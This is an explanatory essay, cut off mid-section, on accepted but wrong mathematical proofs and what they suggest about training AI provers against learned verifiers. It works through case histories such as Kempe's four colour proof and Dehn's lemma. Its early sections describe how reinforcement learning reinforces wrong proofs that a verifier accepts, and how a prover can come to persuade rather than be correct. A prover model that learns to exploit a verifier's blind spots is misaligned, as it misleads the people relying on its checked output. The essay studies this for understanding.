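# What accepted but wrong mathematical proofs reveal about training AI against learned verifiers

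## How proofs are accepted and how models are trained against a verifier

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given definitions and results that mathematicians already accept. For most of history, other mathematicians judged whether a proof was correct, and they occasionally accepted wrong ones, some of which stood for decades. AI developers now also train language models to write proofs. In part of that training, a second model scores the proofs, and its scores determine what the first model learns. Whether human judges' mistakes tell us anything about the second model's mistakes depends on how each comes to accept a proof.

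### Proof, derivation and acceptance

Proofs in mathematics journals mix ordinary language with symbols and omit many steps. An author writes "it follows easily that" and trusts a specialist to supply the missing lines. A formal derivation states every step as a formula in an exact artificial language. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the derivation without understanding what it means. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) takes this distinction from the philosopher Yehuda Rav, for whom a proof has "irreducible semantic content" while a derivation is a syntactic object.

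Philosophers usually explain what makes an ordinary proof correct, given that it is not itself a derivation, by appeal to the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Jeremy Avigad's statement of it: if a proof is correct, "with enough work it can be turned into a formal derivation". On this view, a reader who accepts a proof is judging, knowingly or not, that a derivation exists. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) separates a weak form of the view, on which some derivation of the theorem exists, from a strong form, on which a derivation exists that corresponds to this particular proof. Studying errors requires the strong form, because a proof can be wrong even when its theorem is true and can be derived another way.

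Weatherall and Wolfson reject the Standard View as an account of why proofs are valuable, pointing to incorrect attempts that taught mathematicians a lot. They still grant that when a proof cannot be made formal, its reasoning really does differ from reasoning that works, and that is enough agreement for discussing wrong proofs. They also borrow the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli's term "simil-proof" for what readers actually have in front of them, an argument that looks like a proof and has no obvious errors but may later turn out to be fallacious.

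Acceptance usually begins with refereeing, in which a journal editor sends the manuscript to one or more specialists, who read it and report. According to Fukui's history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the Royal Society received its first written referee reports in the 1830s, and *Nature* has required them for every paper only since 1973. Referees check less than outsiders suppose. Fukui cites interviews in which editors of leading journals described a quick judgement of importance followed by a slow check of correctness, which does not guarantee that the proof is right.

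Later readers do the rest of the work as they study the argument, lecture on it, simplify it and build on it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can check every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. An accepted theorem is therefore one that the relevant experts treat as proved and use in their own work, and many of those who rely on it have never read the proof.

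Mathematicians sometimes accept a proof that never appeared in a journal and doubt one that did. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in the details, and the community accepted it. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture appeared in his own institute's refereed journal in 2021, but most number theorists do not accept it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. A gap here means a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not someone can later fill it. A referee's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired about a year later.

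### How a prover learns from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. The score is called the reward. When the task is to prove theorems, the model that writes the proofs is called the prover, and whatever scores them is called the verifier.

One round of training runs as follows. The prover receives a statement and writes several proofs of it, say eight, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each proof a reward, in the simplest case 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The training algorithm then compares each proof with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the comparison used in a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization.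 Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the reward of one proof and A, its "advantage", says how strongly to push the model towards or away from writing such a proof again. Suppose the verifier accepts two of the eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted proof has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make the text of the accepted proofs more probable and that of the others less so, and moves on to the next statement. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the round teaches nothing.

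Suppose one of the two accepted proofs is wrong. Its advantage is still 1.7, the same as the correct proof's, because the formula doesn't include whether a proof is correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization, in Gupta and Joshi's words, "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains verifiers with the same algorithm and applies a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. In a prover trained this way, the false step in an accepted proof is reinforced as strongly as the sound steps around it.

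A prover rewarded by a fallible verifier can still become very good at proving things. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to give a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed, then used those scores to reward a prover. With a large amount of computation per problem, the finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Human experts graded those solutions. What else a prover learns from this kind of training is an open question.

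### Soundness, completeness and the false-acceptance rate

A verifier is complete if it accepts correct proofs and sound if it rejects incorrect ones. These terms come from theoretical computer science. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces them to 1989 work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim.

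*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) writes v(x, z) for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, on a solution z to a problem x. Completeness requires v to be 1 whenever the prover's own solution is correct. Soundness is broader, requiring v to be 0 for every problem and every incorrect solution that anyone could write, including one written to deceive, so a single accepted wrong proof breaks it. The classical theory tolerates a small chance of error and reduces it by repetition. As *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, if a false claim survives one round of questions with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q to the power T, which for q = 1/2 and twenty rounds is about one in a million. This calculation requires the bound to hold in each round regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, but a model that misreads a step once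 may misread it every time.

Nobody can test a learned verifier on every possible wrong proof, so researchers measure its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi write this as the probability of a reward of 1 given that the response is incorrect. The corresponding measure for completeness is the share of correct proofs that the verifier rejects. Both rates depend on which proofs are tested. Suppose that, of 1,000 wrong proofs, 990 contain algebra mistakes that the verifier always detects and ten leave out a case, which it never detects. The overall false-acceptance rate is 1%, but the rate for omitted cases is 100%. This is why *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls the soundness of a learned verifier "empirical rather than guaranteed".

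The prover's incentives matter as much as the verifier's accuracy. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes a game that rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. A model trained on the prover's reward is a persuasive prover. The term describes what the training rewards and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

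### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a known final answer. If a problem asks for a number, a program can extract the model's number and compare it with an answer key. These checkers err mostly by being too strict, for example by treating "0.5" as different from "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. The checkers do not examine the reasoning, however. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a problem beginning "Prove that" often has no number to compare.

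A formal proof checker is a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in its own exact language. A small core called the kernel determines whether the proof passes, and fluent or confident writing has no effect on the result. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean's language and may differ from the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

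The remaining source is a learned verifier, a model trained to read a proof in ordinary mathematical language and score its correctness. Developers train these models on proofs that experts have graded or, as in *LeanPRM*, on labels that Lean helped to produce. Unlike an answer key or a kernel, a learned verifier can score anything written in prose, but any of its scores can be wrong.

People still take that risk in late 2026 because formal proofs are hard to use for training and for much current research. In September Anthropic's model Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, as Fukui recounts, and in November Lean's community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But these are famous statements, and the proofs took a large effort. The Fermat proof is more than thirteen million lines long, and Buzzard could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine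 with 96 processor cores. Training needs a verdict on each of a great many attempts. Much current research is hard even to state formally. The Xena post describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of new code before any proof can begin, because Lean's standard library lacks the definitions.

The AI-written mathematics of 2026 is mostly prose. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.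 None of the three had a Lean proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted fourteen more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of the subject.

Models may soon translate mathematics into Lean easily enough to weaken this reason for using learned verifiers. That would not help with most arguments outside mathematics. Fukui observes that in medicine or the social sciences, whether a conclusion is correct depends on data and measurement as well as on the argument. Gupta and Joshi find that developers are already extending this style of training to medicine, science and open-ended writing, with language models as judges.

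### A wrong proof that reads well

Here is a short invented example of what a judge of prose has to catch.

> **Claim.** If n is a positive integer, then 13n² + 1 is never a perfect square.
>
> **Proof.** Suppose 13n² + 1 = m² for some positive integer m. Then (m − 1)(m + 1) = 13n². The two factors on the left differ by 2, so they share no prime factor except possibly 2. Since their product is 13 times a square, one of them must be a square, a², and the other 13 times a square, 13b². Hence a² is 2 more or 2 less than a multiple of 13. But a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 or 12 on division by 13, never 2 or 11. This is a contradiction. ∎

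The list of remainders and the algebra are correct. Trying small values of n won't expose the error, since the claim holds for every n from 1 to 179. It fails at 180, where 13 × 180² + 1 = 421,201 = 649². The error is in the sentence beginning "Since their product", which assumes that the factors have no common factor, even though the proof has just allowed that they may share a factor of 2. When both are even, one can be twice a square and the other 26 times a square, as happens at n = 180, where the factors are 648 = 2 × 18² and 650 = 26 × 5².

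A careful reader can find this mistake in a few minutes because only a handful of sentences could contain it. Fukui's own sixty-page attempt at a well-known problem about magic squares rested on a similar mistake. It assumed that an expression that is not the square of a polynomial can never take a square value. But t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, and it equals 1, which is a square, when t = 0. The journal's reviewer declined to look for the mistake and advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean. Doing so forced Fukui to write down the claim that the manuscript had never proved.

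If a verifier accepts the proof about 13n² + 1, the prover receives the full reward, and the next round of training makes it a little more likely to write proofs that skip the awkward case. Which flaws have expert mathematicians missed when they accepted wrong proofs, and how long did it take anyone to find them? Can we predict from that record which wrong proofs a model will learn to write when a learned verifier decides its reward?

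## What counts as an accepted but wrong proof, and how common they are

Lists of mathematicians' mistakes differ in what they count. Richard Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) includes unjustified assumptions, gaps that still need filling, and even some claims offered only as conjectures, so almost any flawed paper would qualify. The blogger Mark Dominus wanted only "major screw-ups", which Cook's *Proofs of false statements* (2008) explains as flawed proofs of false statements that mathematicians accepted for a significant period. This excludes invalid proofs of true theorems, even widely accepted ones.

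A definition between these two is more useful for studying what readers miss. Under it, an accepted but wrong proof meets four conditions. First, its author made it public. Second, mathematicians competent to judge it treated the matter as settled. Third, they relied on it by citing or teaching the result, building on it, or no longer looking for a proof. Fourth, someone later showed that the argument is invalid, whether or not the theorem is true.

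### Four borderline cases

Andrew Wiles's 1993 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem was famous before anyone had checked it, but refereeing caught its error before it was accepted. Wiles announced the argument in June, and *The New York Times* reported it on its front page the next day. According to Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the editor of *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. Two months of questions from one of them, Nick Katz, and a colleague, Luc Illusie, led to a step that Wiles could not justify. In December only the reviewers and a few confidants knew about the gap. Other mathematicians were still asking for a draft, so they could not yet treat the argument as settled.

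Shinichi Mochizuki's *abc* papers, public since 2012, passed refereeing, but the experts never relied on them. Scholze and Stix raised an objection concerning a statement called Corollary 3.12, which Mochizuki rejected. Fukui recounts that Mochizuki is chief editor of the journal that published the papers, but that a special committee that excluded him decided to publish them. If Scholze and Stix are right, the journal accepted a wrong proof that the field had not accepted.

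The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* constructs an equilateral triangle on a line segment. It draws two circles, each centred on one end of the segment and passing through the other, and uses a point where they cross. None of Euclid's axioms guarantees that they cross. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, the circles around (0, 0) and (1, 0) have no common point, because they would have to cross at a height of √3/2, which is irrational. Readers relied on the proof for about two thousand years, so it seems to meet all four conditions.

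Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* attributes the gaps that David Hilbert found in Euclid mostly to Hilbert's habit of thinking in formal systems, which Euclid did not share. Hilbert's formal standard would also condemn practically all of early calculus, in which mathematicians treated infinitely small quantities as zero in one line and as non-zero in the next. It makes more sense to call a proof invalid only if the readers who accepted it would have recognized the flaw once someone pointed it out. By that test, the gaps in Euclid, which later geometers filled, do not make his proofs invalid. The test requires guessing what long-dead readers would have conceded, so it will not settle every case.

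The hardest of the four is a theorem in Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook. It states that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. In 1826 Niels Abel pointed out "exceptions". One is

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is continuous and the series converges for every x. Its sum is x/2 for x between −π and π, but jumps to 0 at x = π. Modern textbooks rule out such cases by requiring uniform convergence, which means that the number of terms needed to keep the error below a given size is the same for every x, whereas in ordinary convergence it may depend on x.

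In 1853 Cauchy restated the theorem and added that the series must converge "always". *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) reports that many scholars take this to mean uniform convergence. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) describes a long debate over whether Cauchy modified the 1821 hypothesis or only clarified it. The logician Abraham Robinson held that in 1821 Cauchy required convergence only at ordinary numbers, which makes the theorem false, and in 1853 also at numbers infinitely close to them, which makes it true. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011) says the 1821 wording may be too ambiguous to show what Cauchy intended, "if Cauchy himself knew".

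On the usual modern reading, Cauchy published a false theorem and Abel exposed it five years later, but on another reading Abel refuted something Cauchy never meant. Nobody can judge a proof without first settling what the statement means, and this also applies when a program or a model checks a paper.

### False theorems and true ones badly proved

A theorem whose proof fails may be false, may be true for another reason, or may become an open question again. *Proof errors* (Bernstein) lists recent examples of all three. In 2002 Amnon Neeman published a counterexample to a theorem in abstract algebra that Jan-Erik Roos had published in 1961 and many people had since used. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math reported counterexamples to more than thirty published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups. One of these claims was part of a published proof of the Unbalanced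 Group Theorem, but Axiom Math (2026) notes that other proofs of that theorem remain valid. Semyon Alesker's retraction of a 1999 theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics* includes the sentence "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

A single counterexample exposes a false theorem, even if the person who finds it has not read the proof. When the theorem is true, no counterexample exists, so someone has to find the bad step in the proof. That step may be a false claim with its own counterexample, as in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but a checker who tests only the final statement will miss it.

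### What human readers have counted

For years the main evidence on how often published proofs are wrong came from George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who reviewed papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport read 51 of these reviews and judged that 17 reported an error, meaning an incorrect statement in a proof or a result that the author had believed correct. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) extended the count to all 84 of Bergman's reviews. Of these, 28 reported errors, and in 11 of the 28 a result was incorrect. So a third of the papers had an error. About 13% had a false result, and about 20% had an error that, as far as Bergman reported, did not make the results false. Lamport wrote the note to correct earlier talks, which had wrongly given one third as the share of papers with false theorems.

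These figures are uncertain. They come from one reviewer, Bergman, in one field, ring theory, and Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, calls the selection of papers non-random. Whether a mistake is an error or a misprint depends on what the author believed, and Lamport had to guess. Lamport is somewhat reassured by having classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. But one review was borderline the second time, and Lamport counted it as error-free to match the earlier total, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The count also omits any errors Bergman missed.

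Most of these papers probably don't qualify as accepted but wrong proofs either, because a critical review does not show that anyone had relied on the result. But two of the eight papers with incorrect results among the first 51 were wrong because they relied on results from two other papers that Bergman had faulted.

Joseph Grcar's 2013 study, *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature*, measured the fraction of papers for which a journal later printed a correction, which is easier to observe than the fraction that contain errors. In Fukui's summary, Grcar found that mathematics publishes very few corrections but is not notably freer of error than other fields. Lamport adds that, by Grcar's own account, mathematicians report few errors through corrections. The low correction rate therefore reflects mathematicians' habits more than their accuracy. Castillo-Ramirez writes in *Could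 AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that authors seldom publicly correct a flawed paper, and that knowledge of the mistake survives only as folklore among specialists.

A published correction can be far from complete. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check statistics papers with Lean. Its developers tested it on three papers with published corrections. The system found every error listed in the corrections, as well as nine problems that weren't listed. Most of the nine were missing conditions for edge cases of a definition, but two were theorems that are false as stated. The developers chose these papers because they knew of the corrections, so the test is not evidence about papers in general.

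### Counts made with AI

Language models can now check thousands of papers. The most informative count for mathematics comes from an October 2026 MathArena study, which co-author Tim Gehrunger summarizes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team used GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded for severity.

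| Outcome of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |
| Edge case: clear intent, but a literal gap | 28% | 22% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

A search of this kind finds false statements but misses bad proofs of true ones. Its 6% should therefore be compared with Bergman's 13% of papers with incorrect results, not with the third that had errors of any kind. The papers are preprints, and many had not been refereed.

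The later figure of 1.5% represents two papers. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors had begun to run AI checks before posting. The other possibility Gehrunger mentions is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

The results are better at the most selective end of the literature. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 of the 207 papers that the *Annals* had published since 2020, favouring those that were easiest to state. An AI audit found that the printed theorem in seven of the papers was false because it lacked a hypothesis, usually a trivial one. For example, Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials omits the condition that n be at least 3, and another paper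 omits the condition that a certain set be non-empty. By October 2, 2026, other groups had produced Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, corrected where necessary. The lack of a formal proof for the other ten is not evidence that they are false.

Kevin Buzzard, a member of that team, told an interviewer in 2019 that he had suddenly become concerned that "all of published math is wrong because mathematicians are not checking the ..." (the passage is reproduced on Slashdot). The results for these fifty theorems don't support that concern. But a Lean proof may differ from the printed one, so the 40 successes confirm the theorems, not every argument the referees accepted.

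The largest count is the hardest to interpret. Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 wrote Lean versions of about 28,000 papers, which the company released in December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), reports that 1,109 of the records, about 4%, are marked as having a disproved key claim. According to the repository, a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong, and its records state that nobody has contacted the authors. People still need to verify whether each formal statement matches the original, according to Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* site. When Browning and colleagues audited their own hand-written statements, they found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50, more than the seven papers whose printed theorems were false. Such mistakes could account for most of the apparent disproofs in Google DeepMind's release.

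*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports AI-detected error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in papers on history. The verdicts come from the AI system itself, which also marked its own attempt wrong for four of the seven Leonhard Euler papers it faulted. The paper also gives the rate for category theory as 0% in some places and 6.1% in others. These problems make the reported rates weak evidence, even for comparing fields.

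In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable their checker was on AI research papers, not mathematics papers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. A little over half were mathematical, and most were minor. Human reviewers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. When the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. Error counts from this kind of checker therefore include some false alarms and miss many real errors.

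Together, these studies suggest that false statements are common in print and that most need only a small repair. Perhaps one paper in ten or twenty has a false result that matters. None of the studies measured how many *relied-on* proofs are wrong. That share is probably smaller, since heavily used proofs get more readers. The studies also cannot count errors that nobody has found.

### Whether the errors are mostly harmless

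Gwern concludes from a large collection of anecdotes that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". In one, Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plain wrong. In another, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting Hilbert's collected papers for publication and reportedly could repair every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in a purported proof of the continuum hypothesis.

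Bergman's reviews support a milder version of this. Two thirds of the reviewed papers had no reported error. Of the 28 papers with errors, Bergman reported incorrect results in 11, which is a large share, but none in the other 17, so a flawed proof led to a true theorem more often than not. More recently, *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to translate papers on economics and computation into Lean, found no "fatal" mistakes. It did find true theorems whose published proofs were incorrect, and an AI agent supplied new proofs.

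Gwern suggests that bad proofs often lead to true theorems because mathematicians have a feel for which statements are true and mostly try to prove those. If so, published theorems have a good record largely because of which statements mathematicians choose to prove, and less because their proofs were checked. A prover without that feel would not have as good a record, even if its readers were just as careful.

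In 1994 members of a mailing list on formal mathematics argued about whether mathematicians had accepted any false theorems. Lyle Burkhead wrote that "we still don't have any", only true ones with incorrect or incomplete proofs. Thomas Forster replied that this was a selection effect, because people do not remember false proofs of false statements. In *Errors in Mathematics* (1994), the algebraic geometer David Mumford offered the Italian school of algebraic geometry as a counterexample to Burkhead. The school produced deep results for some fifty years and then slid into publishing "patent falsehoods", until outsiders no longer knew which of its theorems had been proved.

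*False theorems in print?* (Mumford, 1994) also includes a reply from the number theorist Barry Mazur. Mazur doubted that the selection effect mattered for theorems that others had built on, since the collapse of a whole theory would be hard to forget. Mazur thought isolated errors do little damage because they tend to sit in turgid passages that people skip. Mazur's example was a paper by Morin that gave a wrong proof that all smooth cubic fourfolds, a kind of four-dimensional shape, have a property called rationality. Gino Fano later cited the paper often, but only its correct parts. Cook quotes a related point from Doron Zeilberger, that most papers are "leaves in the web of knowledge" that nobody will use to prove anything else.

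Mazur also conceded that mathematicians "hardly remember anything, false or true", which supports Forster's argument. A false theorem that a few specialists used for a decade may be forgotten, along with the papers that cited it, without undermining a famous theory.

Bernstein's list includes errors that people relied on and that did real damage. In 2022, Mario Berta and colleagues found that a 2010 proof by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio fails, which puts a number of established results in doubt. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that had become an international standard, and published practical attacks on it. Because Bernstein collected errors rather than a random sample of proofs, we can't use the list to estimate how often such errors occur. But it does disprove Burkhead's claim that nothing depends on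 false theorems, and it shows that a wrong proof in cryptography can do harm outside mathematics.

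## False steps on the page that readers passed

The four accepted proofs below each contained a false step that a specialist could have found with pencil and paper, unlike proofs whose fault lay outside the text, for instance in a cited result. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem combines two steps that are each valid alone but not together. Max Dehn's 1910 proof of a lemma about surfaces relies on a construction that fails when the surface is in certain positions. Henri Lebesgue, in 1905, and Henri Dulac, in 1923, each exchanged two operations whose order matters. As far as anyone knows, the main theorem is true in all four cases, so no counterexample to it exposed the error, and someone had to find the false step itself.

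### Kempe's two colour swaps

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that regions with a common border have different colours. The problem is easier to work with if we replace each region with a point, called a vertex, and draw a line between two vertices when their regions share a border. Vertices joined by a line are neighbours and need different colours.

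Kempe supposed that some map needs more than four colours and took one with the fewest vertices. We can assume that every face of the drawing is a triangle. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) explains why. If a face had four or more corners, two of them would not be neighbours, and merging those two would give a smaller graph. Four colours would be enough for the smaller graph, and the same colouring would work for the original if the two merged vertices shared a colour.

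Euler's formula implies that every planar graph has a vertex v with at most five neighbours. By induction on the number of vertices, four colours are enough for the graph without v. Kempe then had to recolour that graph so that v's neighbours use only three colours, which leaves the fourth for v.

The proof is correct when v has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour and every vertex connected to it by a path of red and green vertices form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring legal, since every other coloured vertex next to the chain is blue or yellow. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and v can be red. If the green neighbour is in the chain, a path of red and green vertices joins it to the red neighbour and forms a loop with v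 that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue–yellow chain cannot cross this loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, and v can be blue.

Now suppose that v has five neighbours that use all four colours. Number them in order around v, and say that 1 is red, 2 is blue, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 5 is blue. If the red–green chain from 1 misses 3, or the red–yellow chain from 1 misses 4, a single swap frees red as before. Otherwise a red–green path runs from 1 to 3 and a red–yellow path runs from 1 to 4. Kempe argued as follows:

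1. The red–green path separates 2 from 4, so swapping blue and yellow in 2's chain turns 2 yellow and does not affect 4.
2. The red–yellow path separates 5 from 3, so swapping blue and green in 5's chain turns 5 green and does not affect 3.
3. No neighbour of v is blue any more, so v can be blue.

Either swap is valid on its own. But both paths contain red vertices, so they can cross at a red vertex. Part of the red–yellow path may then lie on 2's side of the red–green loop, where the first swap can turn its yellow vertices blue. This would break the path, which the second swap needs as a barrier.

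The following small example, made up for this purpose, adds three vertices a, b and c outside the ring.

| Vertex | Colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | v, 2, 5, a, b |
| 2 | blue | v, 1, 3, a |
| 3 | green | v, 2, 4, a, c |
| 4 | yellow | v, 3, 5, b, c |
| 5 | blue | v, 1, 4, b |
| a | yellow | 1, 2, 3, b, c |
| b | green | 1, 4, 5, a, c |
| c | red | 3, 4, a, b |

The red–green path is 1–b–c–3 and the red–yellow path is 1–a–c–4, and they cross at c. The blue–yellow chain of 2 consists of 2 and a, and the blue–green chain of 5 consists of 5 and b. If we make both swaps at once, the neighbours a and b both turn blue. If we swap 2's chain first, a turns blue, so 5's blue–green chain now includes a and 3 as well as b. Swapping that chain turns 5 green but 3 blue, and v still has neighbours of all four colours. Starting with 5 fails in the same way.

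The graph does have a four-colouring: v and b blue, 1 and 3 red, 4 and a yellow, and 2, 5 and c green. Kempe could have avoided the problem here by removing vertex 2, which has only four neighbours, but in some planar graphs every vertex has at least five.

In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's proof appeared, Percy Heawood published a map on which its method fails. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that the map is a counterexample to Kempe's argument but not to the four-color theorem itself. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and it also lasted eleven years.

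The error was easy to miss because the five-neighbour case uses twice an argument that the reader has just seen work for four neighbours. The natural drawing also hides the problem. *A renewal approach to prove the Four Color Theorem unplugged, Part II* (2023) compares a figure in which the two chains stay apart, where the proof "seems perfect", with one in which they cross. Trying the method on a few maps might not have helped either. According to *A Victorian Age Proof of the Four Color Theorem* (2009), the known failures require particular graphs with particular partial colourings, and Gethner and colleagues have studied Kempe's proof as an algorithm that sometimes produces a proper colouring. To catch the error, a reader had to redraw the map after the first swap and check whether the red–yellow path was still there.

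Much of Kempe's argument remained useful. With five colours available, a vertex with five neighbours of different colours needs only one swap, so his method proves that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also used some of his ideas in the first correct proof of the four colour theorem, in 1976. Their proof used a computer to check 1,834 configurations. *Some instructive mathematical errors* notes that it too contained relatively minor errors, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 book.

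### Dehn's cuts in a surface

Dehn's lemma states that if a disc in three-dimensional space passes through itself, but not near its edge, then its edge is also the edge of a disc that does not pass through itself. A knot can be untangled into a plain circle exactly when it is the edge of a disc that does not pass through itself. Algebra can sometimes show that a knot is the edge of a disc that crosses itself only away from the edge, and the lemma then implies that the knot can be untangled.

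Dehn proposed removing the crossings by surgery. Where two sheets of the disc pass through each other along a curve, he would cut both along the curve and glue the four edges together in different pairs. In cross-section, this turns an X into two arcs that bend away from each other. He would repeat this until no crossings remained.

Near a single crossing, this always looks possible. The difficulty appears only on the original flat disc, where each closed curve of crossings normally corresponds to two loops, one for each sheet. If the loops are separate, we can exchange the pieces of disc they enclose, and the result is again a disc, with fewer crossings. If the loops intersect, which can happen when three sheets of the surface meet at a point, the pieces overlap and we can't exchange them cleanly.

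Hellmuth Kneser found the gap in 1929, nineteen years after publication, while studying surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. His proof moves the disc into a larger space, with two points over each point of the original, where sheets that used to cross can separate. Repeating the move gives a tower of spaces, and the top one contains a disc without crossings. Papakyriakopoulos then brought the disc down one level at a time. Since only two points lie over each point below, at most two sheets can meet after each descent, and the cutting Dehn intended works.

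Kempe's proof could also go in this group, since it is sound whenever the two chains stay apart. But each of Kempe's swaps is always legal on its own, while Dehn's single operation may be impossible. Spotting Dehn's error instead required tracing each crossing curve back to the flat disc and trying a case with three sheets. Such surfaces are hard to draw, which probably made it easier for readers to mistake the local picture for the whole one.

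Dehn's proof of his lemma is one of two famous accepted proofs that Mumford (1994) described as incomplete in *Re: The Fermat-Wiles Theorem*. The other is Solomon Lefschetz's proof of what is now called the hard Lefschetz theorem, the crowning result of a prize-winning monograph from the 1920s. Mumford recalled a seminar in the 1950s that tried to read the proof and gave up. W. V. D. Hodge had by then proved the theorem by other methods. Lefschetz's readers could not point to what was missing in his argument, as Kneser had done with Dehn's.

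### Lebesgue's projections

Borel sets are the sets we can build from intervals on a line, or rectangles in a plane, by repeatedly taking unions and intersections of sequences of sets. The projection of a set in the plane onto the x-axis consists of every number x for which some point (x, y) belongs to the set.

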